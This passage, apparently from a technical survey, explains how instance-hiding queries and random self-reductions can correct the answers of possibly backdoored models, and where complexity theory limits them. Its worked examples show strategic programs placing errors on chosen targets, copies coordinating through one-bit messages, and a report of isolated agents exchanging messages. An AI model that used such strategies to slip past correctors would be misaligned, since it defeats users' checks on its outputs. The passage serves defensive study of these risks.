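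Each of x₁ and x₂ is uniform on the region, although both always lie on a line with x. The density in step 3 is needed to make x₂ uniform, because choosing x₂ uniformly along the segment would place it near x too often. In a disc centred on x, for example, a point chosen uniformly along a radius has a 50% chance of lying in the inner disc of half the radius, but that disc has only a quarter of the area. In n dimensions, the inner ball has 1/2ⁿ of the volume, or about 0.1% for n = 10. A program that errs everywhere in that ball and nowhere else would then have an error rate of about 0.1%, but would answer half of the second queries incorrectly.

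Goldwasser and colleagues trace the mistake to the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. A line has zero volume, so the distribution of a point conditioned on lying on the line depends on which neighbourhoods are used to approximate the line. The corrector picks a direction from x, so the right neighbourhood is a thin cone with its tip at x. The cone widens with distance from x, and the factor with the power n − 1 accounts for this.

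The corrector then extends the straight line through the two answers back to x. If the points are at distances r₁ and r₂ from x, with answers y₁ and y₂, the estimate is (r₁y₂ − r₂y₁)/(r₁ − r₂). The corrector repeats this with fresh points and returns the median of the estimates instead of taking a majority vote, because real-valued estimates rarely coincide exactly. The median is close to f(x) whenever more than half of the estimates are.

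### The cost in accuracy

In high dimensions, nearly all the volume of a ball is close to its surface, so both points are usually far from the target and close to each other. With 100 inputs and the target at the centre of a ball of radius 1, the points might be 0.99 and 0.98 from the target, which makes the estimate 99y₂ − 98y₁. If both answers are off by 0.001 in opposite directions, the estimate is off by 0.197. This problem does not arise modulo a prime, where an answer is either right or wrong, but a model that predicts real numbers is nearly always slightly off.

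For the corrector to return f(x) to within δ, the theorem for linear functions requires both P and f to be within δ/(20n) of the true labels on at least 99% of inputs. With n = 3,072, the number of colour values in a 32 × 32 image, P's error on those inputs can be at most 1/61,440 of δ. If the user wants answers to within 0.01, P may be off by 0.00000016, about the smallest difference a 32-bit floating-point number near 1 can represent.

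The number of queries, by contrast, does not depend on n. For a failure probability below one in a thousand, the constants in the proof give 5,760 queries. Many are wasted, because the corrector discards any round in which the two points are too close together for a stable estimate, and the proof guarantees only that it keeps at least one round in eight. This selection also weakens the hiding. A query in a kept round can be up to eight times as likely as a sample from D to fall on an input with a bad answer. This factor of eight is the density ratio M from the previous section, and because of it the theorem can tolerate bad answers on only 1% of inputs.

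For a polynomial of degree d, the corrector draws d + 1 points on the segment, each uniform on the region, and interpolates. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this loses at most a factor of order (nd²)^d in accuracy. The table uses the constants in their theorems to show how many times more accurate P must be than the answer the user wants.

| Number of inputs n | Linear | Degree 2 | Degree 3 |
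|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 41 million | 1.5 trillion |
| 100 | 2,000 | 4.1 billion | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| 3,072 | 61,440 | 3.9 trillion | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ |

Double-precision arithmetic has about 16 significant digits, so no ordinary program could meet the last figure. These are upper bounds on the loss, and a more careful proof might lower them, but some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose P returns 0 everywhere on the unit ball, and f is either 0 everywhere or 1 minus the squared distance from the centre. The two candidates differ by 1 at the centre, but with 3,072 inputs they differ by less than 0.02 on all but about one in a trillion points of the ball. The corrector receives only zeros from P in both cases, so its answer at the centre is off by at least one half for one of the two functions. Higher powers of the second function give the general result, a loss of at least n^Ω(d), where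 Ω(d) is some constant multiple of d.

This lower bound applies when the corrector must return nearly f(x) itself, and Goldwasser and colleagues note that labelled random samples would not remove it. For degree 2 and 3,072 inputs, the example proves that a loss of about 28 is unavoidable. The loss in the table is 3.9 trillion, so much better correctors may exist.

The tolerance δ also weakens security, because a strategic program can place the corrector's answer anywhere within δ of f(x). If the user turns a score into a decision, such as whether to audit a filing, any score within δ of the threshold is unprotected. Goldwasser and colleagues' second theorem for linear functions removes this freedom on average. It assumes the noise in the labels is symmetric and independent of the input, and uses labelled samples to estimate how far P's errors shift the result. After the corrector subtracts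 this shift, its expected answer is exactly f(x), and the loss grows more slowly than n. However, the theorem is only useful for very large n. With the constants in the published proof, the bound on the failure probability exceeds 1 until the corrector has about 2 × 10¹⁷ samples. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing for a model with 3,072 inputs, even if the method works well in practice.

All these theorems assume that D is uniform on the region. Real data are seldom uniform, so the user would have to measure P on uniformly random inputs, most of which may look nothing like the data.

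### Classifiers made of a few parities

For classifiers that take a list of yes-or-no features and return yes or no, Goldwasser and colleagues use P to build a complete replacement for it before any target x arrives. They call this *global* mitigation, in contrast to *local* mitigation, which handles one target at a time. The queries cannot leak anything about x because they do not depend on it.

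Each feature and the output here is either +1 or −1. A *parity* is the product of some subset of the features, and every function of n features can be written as a weighted sum of parities in exactly one way. For example, the majority of three features is ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − ½x₁x₂x₃. These weights are the function's Fourier coefficients. A function is *τ-heavy* if each weight is either 0 or at least τ in absolute value, so the majority of three features is ½-heavy no matter how many irrelevant features the input also has.

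The corrector first runs the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which finds the parities with large weights in P. There are 2ⁿ parities, too many to test one by one, so the algorithm groups them by which of the first few features they include. It estimates the total squared weight of each group from P's answers to pairs of random inputs that agree on the remaining features. It then drops the groups with small totals and splits the rest further. Because the squared weights add up to at most 1, only a few groups remain after each step.

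If P errs rarely enough, its weights differ from the true ones by at most τ/3. For the majority function, the four parities that matter then have weights of at least 1/3 in P, and all the others have at most 1/6. A cut-off between those values selects exactly the right four, so a strategic program cannot change the list. The corrector then estimates the four weights from trusted labelled samples, without using P. The supplier could therefore influence the result only through the list, which is almost certain to be the same for every program with a low enough error rate. As a result, the total variation distance between the replacements obtained from any two such programs is negligible, and an attacker has no tolerance δ to exploit.

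The method covers functions that depend on at most d features, known as *juntas*, and decision trees of depth at most d. Their nonzero weights are at least 2^(1−d) in size, so the maximum error rate the theorem allows, (τ/12)², shrinks quickly as d grows. It is 0.17% for the majority of three features and 0.04% for decision trees of depth 3 in general. For trees of depth 10 it is one in 38 million, and confirming such a rate with random samples would take more than 100 million labels. Once P's squared error reaches τ², the approach fails, because P can then leave out a whole parity and the algorithm cannot find it.

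The corrector must also take less computation than training a new model from the labelled samples. For trees whose depth is the logarithm of the number of features, it runs in polynomial time, while researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method can learn even the corresponding juntas from random samples alone. D must again be uniform, which for yes-or-no features means that every combination is equally likely. The features of a tax filing depend on one another, so their distribution is far from uniform.

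### Searching for reductions automatically

Building hidden queries for other functions requires an identity that expresses f(x) in terms of f's values at random points. Until recently, mathematicians had to find such identities by hand. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (Erata et al.) presents Bitween, software that searches for them using only the outputs of a program for f.

Bitween draws random pairs of x and r and records the program's answers at the standard query forms, such as x, x + r and x · r. It then forms all products of these answers up to a set degree, usually 2 or 3, and uses regression to look for a combination that equals a chosen answer. It repeatedly drops the terms with small coefficients and refits until only a few terms are left. It rounds the remaining coefficients to simple fractions, and a computer algebra system checks whether the resulting equation holds exactly.

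In a test on 80 functions from mathematics and machine learning, this procedure found reductions for 43. Erata and colleagues then gave a language model, Claude Opus 4.1, access to the regression and the algebra checker, and let it propose its own query forms. The model found reductions for 64 functions. Without the two tools, it found reductions for about 51 and returned 172 equations that failed the check, compared with 26 when it had the tools. Newer models would probably find more reductions.

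One of the discoveries concerns the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which neural networks use to turn any number into one between 0 and 1. Write a for σ(x + r) and b for σ(r). Then

σ(x) = a(b − 1)/(2ab − a − b).

Erata and colleagues believe this is the first known reduction for the sigmoid. It follows from the odds σ/(1 − σ), which equal eˣ. The odds at x are therefore the odds at x + r divided by the odds at r, and rewriting this in terms of σ gives the formula. For x = 1 and r = 2, a is 0.9526 and b is 0.8808, and the formula gives 0.731, which is σ(1).

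### Does x + r hide a real number?

Erata and colleagues suggest using the identity for instance hiding. A weak device with a private x would send r to one powerful helper and x + r to another. Their definition requires both queries to be uniform, but their experiments draw r from the real numbers between −10 and 10. The second query is then spread evenly from x − 10 to x + 10 instead of over the original interval, so a query of 15 shows the helper that x is at least 5.

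For correction, the total variation distance between x + r and D is |x|/20, which is 0.2 for x = 4 and 0.5 for x = 10. For x = 10, a strategic program that errs only outside the interval would spoil half of the rounds. No distribution for r would make the hiding perfect unless x is 0, because the two queries always differ by x and so have different averages.

A wider range for r improves the hiding. If r is uniform between −500 and 500 and the user measures P on that range, the distance for any x between −10 and 10 is at most 0.01. But in double-precision arithmetic the sigmoid rounds to 1 for inputs above about 37, so in nearly half of the rounds both answers would be 1 and the formula would become 0/0. Periodic functions such as the sine avoid this problem because a random angle added to x and reduced to a single turn is exactly uniform.

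Some of the identities that the language model found hide even less. For f(x) = e^(x²), it found that f(x)f(y) = f(√(x² + y²)). A corrector could choose y at random and query √(x² + y²), but this query is never smaller than |x|, so it reveals an upper limit on the size of the target. For the logarithm, one identity relates f(xⁿ) to f(x), and for positive x and a known n, the query xⁿ reveals x completely. The algebra checker confirms that an identity is true but doesn't check whether its queries hide the target.

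Bitween's failures are also inconclusive, since only a proof can show that a function has no reduction of a given kind. Its best version found no reduction for 16 of the 80 functions, but it can try only some of the infinitely many possible query forms, and its regression covers only low degrees.

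## Deciding whether a function can be hidden at all

Some functions provably have no hidden queries of a given kind. For the simplest kind, a single query whose answer reveals f(x), the proof takes a few lines.

### One query and no secret

Suppose a corrector sends one query y, and anyone who sees y and its correct answer can work out f(x) without knowing the corrector's coin tosses. Paraphrasing works this way, because the answer to the reworded question is also the answer to the original.

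*Lemma.* If y has the same distribution for every target input, then f is constant.

*Proof.* Take any two inputs x and x′. Their queries have the same distribution, so some query y can arise from both. The rule that computes the result uses only y and its correct answer, so it returns the same value for both inputs. That value must equal both f(x) and f(x′), so f(x) = f(x′).

If the query may reveal the length of x, the same proof shows that f is constant on all inputs of a given length. The lemma also extends to imperfect hiding. Suppose the rule is right with probability at least 1 − β for every input, and f(x) and f(x′) differ. The rule then returns f(x) with probability at least 1 − β when the target is x, and at most β when it is x′, so the two query distributions are at least 1 − 2β apart in total variation distance. For example, if a paraphraser preserves the answer 95% of the time,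 its query distributions for a question with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no" are at least 0.9 apart.

A query that leaks only the answer can still be useful for correction. Beaver (1990), in *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems*, describes such reductions, which turn every yes-input into a random yes-input of the same length and every no-input into a random no-input of the same length. The leaked fact is f(x), so the bound e/p for a leaked fact applies. If 2% of tax filings are fraudulent (p) and a program errs on 0.1% of all filings (e), its answer to a query for a fraudulent filing can be wrong with probability up to 5%.

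To hide the answer as well, a corrector must make several queries, as in the line recipe, or keep a secret for decoding. For the discrete logarithm, one query and a secret are enough. Modulo 11, every number x from 1 to 10 is a power of 2, and f(x) is the exponent that gives x. For the target 9, suppose the corrector draws the secret exponent r = 7. It multiplies 9 by 2⁷, which is 7 modulo 11, and gets the query 63, or 8 modulo 11. Since 8 = 2³, the correct answer to the query is 3. Subtracting 7 gives −4, which is 6 modulo 10, and 2⁶ = 64 is indeed 9 modulo 11. The query is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 10, and without r, one can't infer anything about 6 from the answer 3.

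As Beaver notes, this scheme leaks the base and the modulus if they are part of the input. He removes the leak by fixing both for each input length.

### Hiding from a single oracle

In Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian's setting, the user may exchange many messages with one *oracle*, a helper with unlimited computing power that sees all the messages. Their main theorem concerns NP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. An example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a given logical formula is true for some assignment of true and false to its variables. A function is *NP-hard* if a fast method for computing it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

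*Theorem (Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian).* If f is NP-hard, no polynomial-time user can compute f(x) by querying one oracle while hiding everything about x except its length from the oracle, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its third level.

The polynomial hierarchy is a sequence of problem classes that starts with "is there a solution?" and adds another "for every" or "there is" at each level, as in "is there a move that wins against every reply?" A collapse to the third level would mean that three of these phrases are enough to express every question in the hierarchy, which most complexity theorists think is false.

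The theorem's proof extends the lemma's. Suppose we record one possible conversation between the user and the oracle for each input length. If the hiding is perfect, the same conversation could have arisen from any x of that length, so for every x, some string of coin tosses would have made the user send exactly the recorded messages. Those coin tosses, combined with x and the recorded answers, yield f(x), so they are a short certificate for its value, whether "yes" or "no". In Beaver's terms, f belongs to both NP/poly and coNP/poly. Here "poly" stands for the limited extra information supplied for each length, which in this case is the recorded conversation. A satisfiable formula has an obvious certificate, but nobody knows of short certificates for all unsatisfiable formulas, and their existence would collapse the hierarchy.

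Beaver also proved, without any assumption about the hierarchy, that almost all yes-or-no functions have no such scheme. If a function has such a scheme, its table of values has a description of polynomial length, and hardly any tables have descriptions that short. With 20-bit inputs, the table has 1,048,576 entries, and fewer than one table in a million has a description more than 20 bits shorter than the table. But most of these tables belong to functions that nobody would want to compute. When a trained model computes a function, the model's weights and code are a comparatively short description of it.

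Hiding the input x from a single oracle can be trivial when the function f has a short description. The oracle sends a program for f, and the user runs it on x. The oracle learns nothing about x, but this method doesn't correct any error the program makes there.

### Hiding each query separately

A corrector for a program without memory needs less than Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian require, because each query has to hide x only on its own. For example, to compute the permanent of an n × n matrix, one takes every way of choosing n entries with exactly one in each row and column, multiplies the entries in each choice, and adds up the products. This is as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem, and therefore NP-hard. But the permanent is a polynomial of degree n in the entries, so modulo a large enough prime the line recipe can compute it with n + 1 queries, each of which hides the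 matrix on its own. An oracle that saw all the queries could work out the line and recover the matrix.

Feigenbaum and Fortnow showed that query-by-query hiding is also possible for the hardest problems in some much larger classes, including PSPACE (problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory) and EXPTIME (problems solvable in exponential time). So a function can be extremely hard and still have a random self-reduction.

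For NP, by contrast, they proved that if an *NP-complete* problem (an NP-hard problem that is in NP) has a non-adaptive random self-reduction, then the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its third level. "Non-adaptive" means that the corrector chooses all its queries before seeing any answers. It may make any number of queries that is polynomial in the input length.

Their proof turns the reduction into a way of proving that a formula x is unsatisfiable. Suppose the reduction makes ten queries. A verifier runs it 9,000 times and sends all the coin tosses to a powerful but untrusted prover, who must answer the resulting 90,000 queries and supply a satisfying assignment for every "yes". The prover can therefore cheat only by answering "no" when the correct answer is "yes".

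The verifier also knows how many "yes" answers to expect. Because the queries are hidden, the probability that the third query, for example, is satisfiable is the same for every x of a given length. The verifier therefore needs only ten such probabilities for each length, supplied in advance.

If x is satisfiable, the prover has to give a false "no" in essentially every run, so it must give at least 900 of them for one of the ten queries. But the verifier rejects if the number of "yes" answers for any query falls 600 or more short of the expected number. The prover can therefore succeed only if chance has produced about 300 more satisfiable formulas than expected, which has a probability of at most about two in a billion for any one query. Unsatisfiable formulas would then have short interactive proofs, and the hierarchy would collapse.

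Adaptive reductions are harder to rule out. One false answer changes the later queries and may make more of them satisfiable, which lets the prover give more false answers. In the proof, the number of false answers the prover can give roughly doubles with every round of queries, so Feigenbaum and Fortnow could extend the theorem only to reductions whose number of rounds grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length.

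These theorems leave open whether a corrector could work without exact hiding, for example by letting its query distribution depend somewhat on x. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2005), in *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems*, answered this question for non-adaptive correctors. They placed no condition on the queries and required only that the corrector work for every program with a low enough error rate. If an NP-complete problem has such a corrector, the hierarchy again collapses to its third level. *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (2013) states the theorem for any permitted error rate of the form 1/nᶜ, where n is the input length and c is a constant. Requiring a more accurate program therefore doesn't help, unless the permitted error rate falls faster than every such fraction.

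As in Katz and Trevisan's converse, the verifier first assumes the answer "no" to every query that the corrector makes far more often than uniform sampling would. The verifier must still estimate how many of the remaining queries are satisfiable, and this number may now depend on x. Bogdanov and Trevisan solve this by placing one of the corrector's queries at a random position among many uniformly random formulas. The verifier compares the number of "yes" answers with the number expected, so the prover can give only a few false answers without being caught, and it cannot tell which formula is the corrector's query.

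According to the survey *Average-Case Complexity*, correctors that make adaptive queries remain possible, as do correctors that use the program's code as well as its answers. Some problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, have adaptive reductions from every input to random ones. Bogdanov and Trevisan explain that these reductions start from approximate problems that have certificates for both "yes" and "no" answers, so the problems are unlikely to be NP-hard.

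### Answers that come with proofs

Correctors need a bound on the program's error rate. *Instance-hiding proof systems* don't, because they give the user evidence that the answer is correct. Beaver, Feigenbaum and Shoup (1991) introduced them in *Hiding Instances in Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems*. A dishonest prover can make the user reject, but has almost no chance of making the user accept a wrong value. It also learns only the length of x.

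With several provers who cannot communicate, such systems exist for exactly those yes-or-no functions for which both answers have certificates checkable in exponential time. For n-bit inputs, Beaver and colleagues use n + 1 pairs of provers. One member of each pair supplies the value of a polynomial at a random-looking point, and both then prove that it is correct. The user need not assume the provers are honest, but the provers must be able to construct proofs, which is a much stronger requirement than being right on most inputs.

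Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian's proof requires perfect hiding, because with even a tiny imperfection the recorded conversation might be impossible for some x. *Instance-Hiding Interactive Proofs* (Mu and Vasudevan, 2024) extends their limit to one-prover proofs with imperfect hiding, provided the total variation distance shrinks faster than 1/nᶜ for every constant c. NP-hard problems have no such proofs unless the hierarchy collapses. This result does not cover constant distances such as 1%, which a corrector can often tolerate, but Bogdanov and Trevisan's theorem applies to non-adaptive correctors whatever their distance.

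Mu and Vasudevan also found that if a problem that is hard on average has an instance-hiding proof, then there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. They left open what instance-hiding proofs can achieve when the instance only has to be hidden from a prover with limited computing power.

### Several oracles and a polynomial

A user can hide the input of even an NP-hard function by using several oracles that cannot communicate during the procedure. For a yes-or-no function f of n bits, Beaver and Feigenbaum's method uses n + 1 oracles. It first extends f from bits to a larger set of numbers so that the user can apply the line recipe.

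For every list of bits y with f(y) = 1, take the product of n factors, with xᵢ as the factor wherever yᵢ is 1 and 1 − xᵢ wherever yᵢ is 0. If x is a list of bits, this product is 1 when x = y and 0 otherwise. The sum of all these products is a polynomial g of degree at most n that agrees with f on every list of bits. It also has a value when the xᵢ are other numbers modulo a prime, and this larger function is called the *low-degree extension* of f. For the majority of three bits, it simplifies to

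g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − 2x₁x₂x₃.

Suppose the target is (1, 0, 1), whose majority is 1, and the arithmetic is modulo 5. The user draws a random direction, such as (2, 3, 1), and adds 1, 2, 3 and 4 times this direction to the target. This gives the points (3, 3, 2), (0, 1, 3), (2, 4, 4) and (4, 2, 0), and the user sends each to a different oracle. The correct answers are 0, 3, 3 and 3. The interpolation weights for degree 3 are 4, −6, 4 and −1, so the weighted sum is −18 + 12 − 3 = −9, or 1 modulo 5. Each oracle receives one uniformly random triple, whose distribution does not depend on the target.

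Beaver saves one oracle by running the procedure for both possible values of the first bit and keeping the result that applies. A later change of variables, which Feigenbaum and Fortnow describe, lowers the degree to about n/log n. For 1,000-bit inputs, this cuts the number of queries from 1,001 to roughly 100, so by the union bound the tolerable error rate rises from about 0.05% to about 0.5%.

If the oracles cannot collude even beforehand, two are enough for any function, and *Encrypted Queries to Multiple Oracles* (1990) reports that some functions need two. Somebody has to prepare this pair specially. In essence, the preparer gives one oracle a table of random bits and the other the table of f combined with those bits by exclusive-or, then shifts both tables by a secret amount and gives each oracle half of the secret. The user collects the two halves, asks both oracles about the shifted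 input and combines their answers. Each table on its own is random, so a model could memorise it but could not learn it from examples.

### Why a trained model doesn't supply the extension

The n + 1 oracle method seems to suit a model without memory, since separate sessions can serve as separate oracles. But the oracles must compute the polynomial g, while the model learned f. In the majority example, only 8 of the 125 possible triples consist of bits. The other 117, such as (3, 3, 2), have no answer in the original task. With 20 yes-or-no features and arithmetic modulo 23, fewer than one query in 10²⁰ is a list of bits. The model's accuracy on natural inputs is therefore no evidence of its accuracy on the corrector's queries. Many functions agree with f on every list of bits, and ordinary training does not favour g over the others.

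Training a model on g instead requires computing values of g, which may be far harder than computing f. For example, let f(y) be 1 if the assignment y satisfies a fixed formula and 0 otherwise, which is easy to check. If every xᵢ is one half, each product in g equals 1/2ⁿ, so g is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ⁿ. Computing a single value of g can therefore require counting all the satisfying assignments. In general, one training label is a sum over up to 2ⁿ values of f, which is about a million values for 20 features and about 10³⁰ for 100.

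This also explains why the method works for complete problems in PSPACE and EXPTIME. As Feigenbaum and Fortnow show, those classes are powerful enough to compute the sums, so a program for the original problem can also answer queries about g once they are translated into instances of that problem. For some simple functions, such as majority, g has a short formula, but then the user can usually compute f without a model.

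### Limits on what a learned function allows

For trained models, a corrector must also take less work than learning the function afresh from labelled samples. A theorem by Feldman (2009), which Goldwasser and colleagues apply to backdoors, shows that access to a model gives no general advantage. The theorem covers algorithms that must work for every distribution D and find a rule almost as accurate as the best one in some class. Any such algorithm that chooses which inputs to have labelled can be replaced by one that uses only random labelled samples and takes about as long.

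The conversion draws a large sample and runs the original algorithm on the uniform distribution over that sample. When the algorithm queries a sampled input, the conversion returns the known label. Any other input has probability zero under this distribution, so its label can be arbitrary. The algorithm works for every distribution, so it must work for this one, and a large enough sample ensures that the resulting rule is also accurate under D. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this limit applies even when the model's answers are exactly the true labels.

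The argument fails if the algorithm only has to work for uniform D, because the small world is far from uniform. Parities with noisy labels are the standard example. Cryptographers widely believe that learning them from random samples is infeasible, but the Goldreich–Levin algorithm finds them easily with queries. The previous section's theorems assume a uniform D, and this is part of why correction is easier than learning.

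A convenient D is still not enough if f has no structure. Goldwasser and colleagues consider a function whose value at each n-bit input is an independent coin toss, and a corrector that must build a complete replacement for the model. With a million samples and a million queries, the corrector obtains at most two million of the function's values. For 30-bit inputs, that is 0.2% of all values, and it can only guess the rest, so the replacement is right on about 50.1% of inputs. A learner without the model can match this accuracy with about four million random samples.

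A corrector that handles one target at a time fails for a related reason. Suppose two plausible candidates for f differ at x but disagree on at most a fraction ε of inputs under D. A program that computes the first candidate has an error rate of at most ε whichever one is correct. The corrector gets the same answers from the program in both cases, so it cannot be reliable at x in both. This problem does not arise for functions of the form ax modulo 101, because any two different ones agree only at 0, but it does arise for tax rules if one plausible version contains an exemption that affects a single filer.

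In the game of Christiano and colleagues, the attacker chooses the correct function and the input is drawn at random. As Goldwasser and colleagues describe this game, the defender must recover the correct answer at that input and may inspect the model's code, but has no correctly labelled samples. The task is not trivial, because the attacker can plant the error after the input is drawn. In their own setting, Goldwasser and colleagues let the attacker choose the input and assume that nature chose the function.

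The two settings fit different threats. If Eve wants a particular friend's filing to pass, she chooses the input, and a guarantee for random inputs may not cover that filing. If she also helped define which filings count as fraudulent, the assumption that nature chose the function is doubtful. Christiano and colleagues proved that defence is possible in some cases and impossible in others. The impossible cases use cryptographic obfuscation, which hides how a program works without changing what it computes, so access to the code does not always help.

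### What the theorems mean for one model

The theorems about NP apply to problems whose inputs grow without limit. For a single input length, f is a finite table, and terms such as "NP-hard" and "polynomial time" do not apply. So even if a theorem rules out a reduction for satisfiability in general, one might still work on formulas with up to 200 variables, using a method that would take too much computation for 2,000. The formulas that a particular model receives may also share structure that satisfiability as a whole lacks.

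Conversely, a function can lack a practical corrector even if none of these theorems applies to it. If the only known reduction makes 10,000 queries per round, the union bound guarantees a successful vote only for error rates below 1 in 20,000. Confirming such a rate at 95% confidence takes about 60,000 labelled samples with no errors.

Tasks such as recognising tax fraud or objects in photographs have no mathematical definition that extends to inputs of every length, so complexity theory does not classify them. The argument from two plausible candidates still applies, because it concerns one model, one distribution and one error rate. Random labelled samples will rarely show which candidate is correct, since few of them fall where the two differ.

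## Preventing the model from combining several queries

The guarantee for correctors assumes P is a fixed function whose answer to each query depends only on that query. But chat systems keep a history of the conversation, and agents built on language models can store notes or send messages. Such a system may be able to combine queries that individually reveal nothing about the target input.

Suppose f(x) = 7x modulo 101 and the target is 37, so the right answer is 57. The corrector draws r = 48, queries 85 and then 48, and subtracts the second answer from the first. P stores its previous query. If that query minus the current one is 37, P adds 1 to the correct answer, and otherwise it answers correctly. P therefore answers 90 to the first query and 34 instead of 33 to the second, and the corrector computes 56. Nearly every round gives 56, so the vote also gives 56. Two successive random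 inputs differ by exactly 37 once in 101 times, so a user who measured P on random samples would find an error rate of about 1%. With a modulus near a million, the rate would be about one in a million. Sending the two queries in random order would barely help, because P would only have to check for a difference of −37 as well.

Each query on its own has the same distribution whether the target is 37 or 38, so the total variation distance between its two distributions is 0. For the pair of queries, the distance is 1, because the two queries always differ by exactly the target.

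*Program Result Checking against Adaptive Programs and in Cryptographic Settings* (Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, 1989) considers this problem in result checking, which tests a program's answer by querying the program on other inputs. An *adaptive program* is one whose answers may depend on earlier queries. The term is distinct from *adaptive reduction*, in which the corrector's queries depend on earlier answers. A user can stop an adaptive program from combining queries by using fresh sessions, separate copies, different models or encryption.

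### Fresh sessions

The simplest remedy is to restart P for every query. For ordinary code, this includes deleting any files the program has written. For a language model, it means opening a new session, because the model can use everything in its *context window*, the text it takes in at once. Putting all four cross-products of the multiplication corrector into one prompt would save calls, but the model could then recover both factors with two additions before writing its first answer.

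A new session is fresh only if nothing carries over from the last one. A memory feature that saves notes between conversations would break this condition, and so would a folder that several sessions can read. Cues outside the query text, such as timing, can also link sessions.

With four queries per round, a vote over 11 rounds needs 44 sessions if each query gets its own. Four longer sessions would hide the factors equally well if each handled one of the four cross-products for all 11 rounds. Each session would then receive 11 pairs, each disguised with new random values, and these pairs are independent and uniform whatever the factors are.

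The vote would be much weaker, however, because a session with a memory can concentrate its errors in a few votes. For example, it could err in the first six rounds whenever its first pair falls in a chosen 1.8% of all pairs, and answer correctly otherwise. Its average error rate would be 6/11 of 1.8%, or 1%. Four such sessions would make about 7% of votes wrong. With 44 fresh sessions and the same error rate, at most 1.6 votes in a million would be wrong. Four sessions with a 1% error rate could not do much worse than 7%, because their 44 answers contain 0.44 errors on average and a wrong vote needs at least six errors, so the probability of a wrong vote is at most 0.44/6, or 7.3%.

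### Separate copies

A user can also run several copies of the model and send each a different query. The theorem about correctors allows the copies to agree on a strategy in advance, but not to exchange messages while they work.

Beaver makes the same distinction for helpers that compute a function without learning its input. In one of his two models, the helpers may collude before the procedure starts but cannot communicate once it is running. The queries that a helper receives must be independent of x even if that helper knows how every other helper would answer any possible query, but the helper does not know which queries the others received.

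For correctors, suppose copy 1 errs on a set E₁, copy 2 on a set E₂ and so on, and these sets are fixed before the corrector makes its random draws. Each query still falls in its copy's error set with probability at most e, so the bound ke holds however the sets are related. Identical copies of one model are an extreme case of a shared strategy, since they have the same weights, error set and backdoor. The guarantee covers them, provided the strategy was already in place when the user measured e.

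Beaver states in his introduction that an adversary's attack cannot depend on information the adversary cannot obtain, and that one can treat such an attack more like an accidental failure.

Messages between copies undermine this principle, even if they are only one bit long. Suppose copy 1 receives x + r and copy 2 receives r. The copies agree in advance on a set A that contains a tenth of all inputs. Copy 1 always answers correctly, but it also sends copy 2 a bit that is 1 if its query is in A. Copy 2 answers incorrectly if the bit is 1 and its own query plus 37 is in A. When the user tests the copies on independent random inputs, both conditions hold, and copy 2 errs, 1% of the time. When the target x is 37, however, copy 2's query plus 37 equals copy 1's query, so both conditions hold whenever copy 1's query is in A, and copy 2 errs 10% of the time.

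With a suitable set A, one bit can raise the error probability at a chosen target from e to the square root of e. Seven bits can raise it from 1% to 100%, because copy 1 can then report which of 128 equal groups of inputs its query belongs to.

Isolation can also fail in practice. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated AI agents had exchanged messages.

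### Queries that stay hidden when copies pool them

If a few copies might communicate, the corrector can choose queries that hide x even from copies that pool their queries. Beaver defines a *(k, m)-locally random reduction* as one that makes m queries, where the joint distribution of any k of them is the same for every x of a given length. The line recipe is the case k = 1, since two points on the line are enough to find x.

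To protect against two copies that pool their queries, the corrector replaces the random line with a random curve of degree 2. For the product of 37 and 58 modulo 101, it might draw the polynomials

p(u) = 37 + 10u + 3u² and q(u) = 58 + 20u + 5u².

For each u from 1 to 5, it sends the pair (p(u), q(u)) to a different copy. The pairs are (50, 83), (69, 17), (94, 62), (24, 16) and (61, 81), and their products modulo 101 are 9, 62, 71, 81 and 93. The product p(u)q(u) has degree 4 in u, so these five values determine it. Its value at u = 0 is 5·9 − 10·62 + 10·71 − 5·81 + 93 = −177, which is 25 modulo 101, the correct product.

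Any two of the five pairs are jointly uniform, whatever the factors are, but any three determine both polynomials and so reveal 37 and 58. If two copies share their queries with each other, the bound ke still holds, as long as the user measures e by sending the copies independent random inputs while they can communicate in the same way.

This protection requires more queries and therefore a more accurate program. The line recipe needs three queries for a product and tolerates error rates below 1/6, while the version with five queries tolerates only rates below 1/10. Beaver's example multiplies two numbers with 21 queries, any ten of which hide both factors, which lowers the limit to 1/42, or 2.4%. In general, a polynomial of degree d requires dk + 1 queries to hide the target from any k copies that pool their queries.

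### Different models

Sending the queries to models from different suppliers makes communication less likely, because the models run on different companies' machines. The models may still share weaknesses, for example from training on the same data, but the theorem does not require their errors to be independent.

The user must measure each model's error rate separately, and the probability that a round fails is then at most the sum of those rates. If four models err on 0.5%, 1%, 1% and 3% of inputs, the bound is 5.5%. Sending all four queries to fresh sessions of the best model would give a bound of 2%, so a user who can enforce isolation between sessions does not improve the bound by adding weaker models. Different models help when the user doubts that the sessions are isolated, or when a construction requires helpers that have never agreed on a strategy, a requirement that copies of one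 model cannot meet.

### Encrypted queries to one party

Cryptographers faced a similar problem in *delegation*, where a weak client has a powerful server carry out a computation and wants a proof that the result is correct. Some efficient proofs require several provers who cannot communicate, because the client checks their answers against each other. In *Delegating Computation via No-Signaling Strategies*, Kalai (2018) describes a method that Biehl and colleagues proposed for replacing these provers with one server.

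The method can use *fully homomorphic encryption*, which lets anyone with an encryption of m and a program C produce an encryption of C(m) without learning m. The client encrypts each prover's question under a separate, newly generated key and sends the encrypted questions to the server. The server computes every prover's answer under encryption, and the client decrypts and checks the answers.

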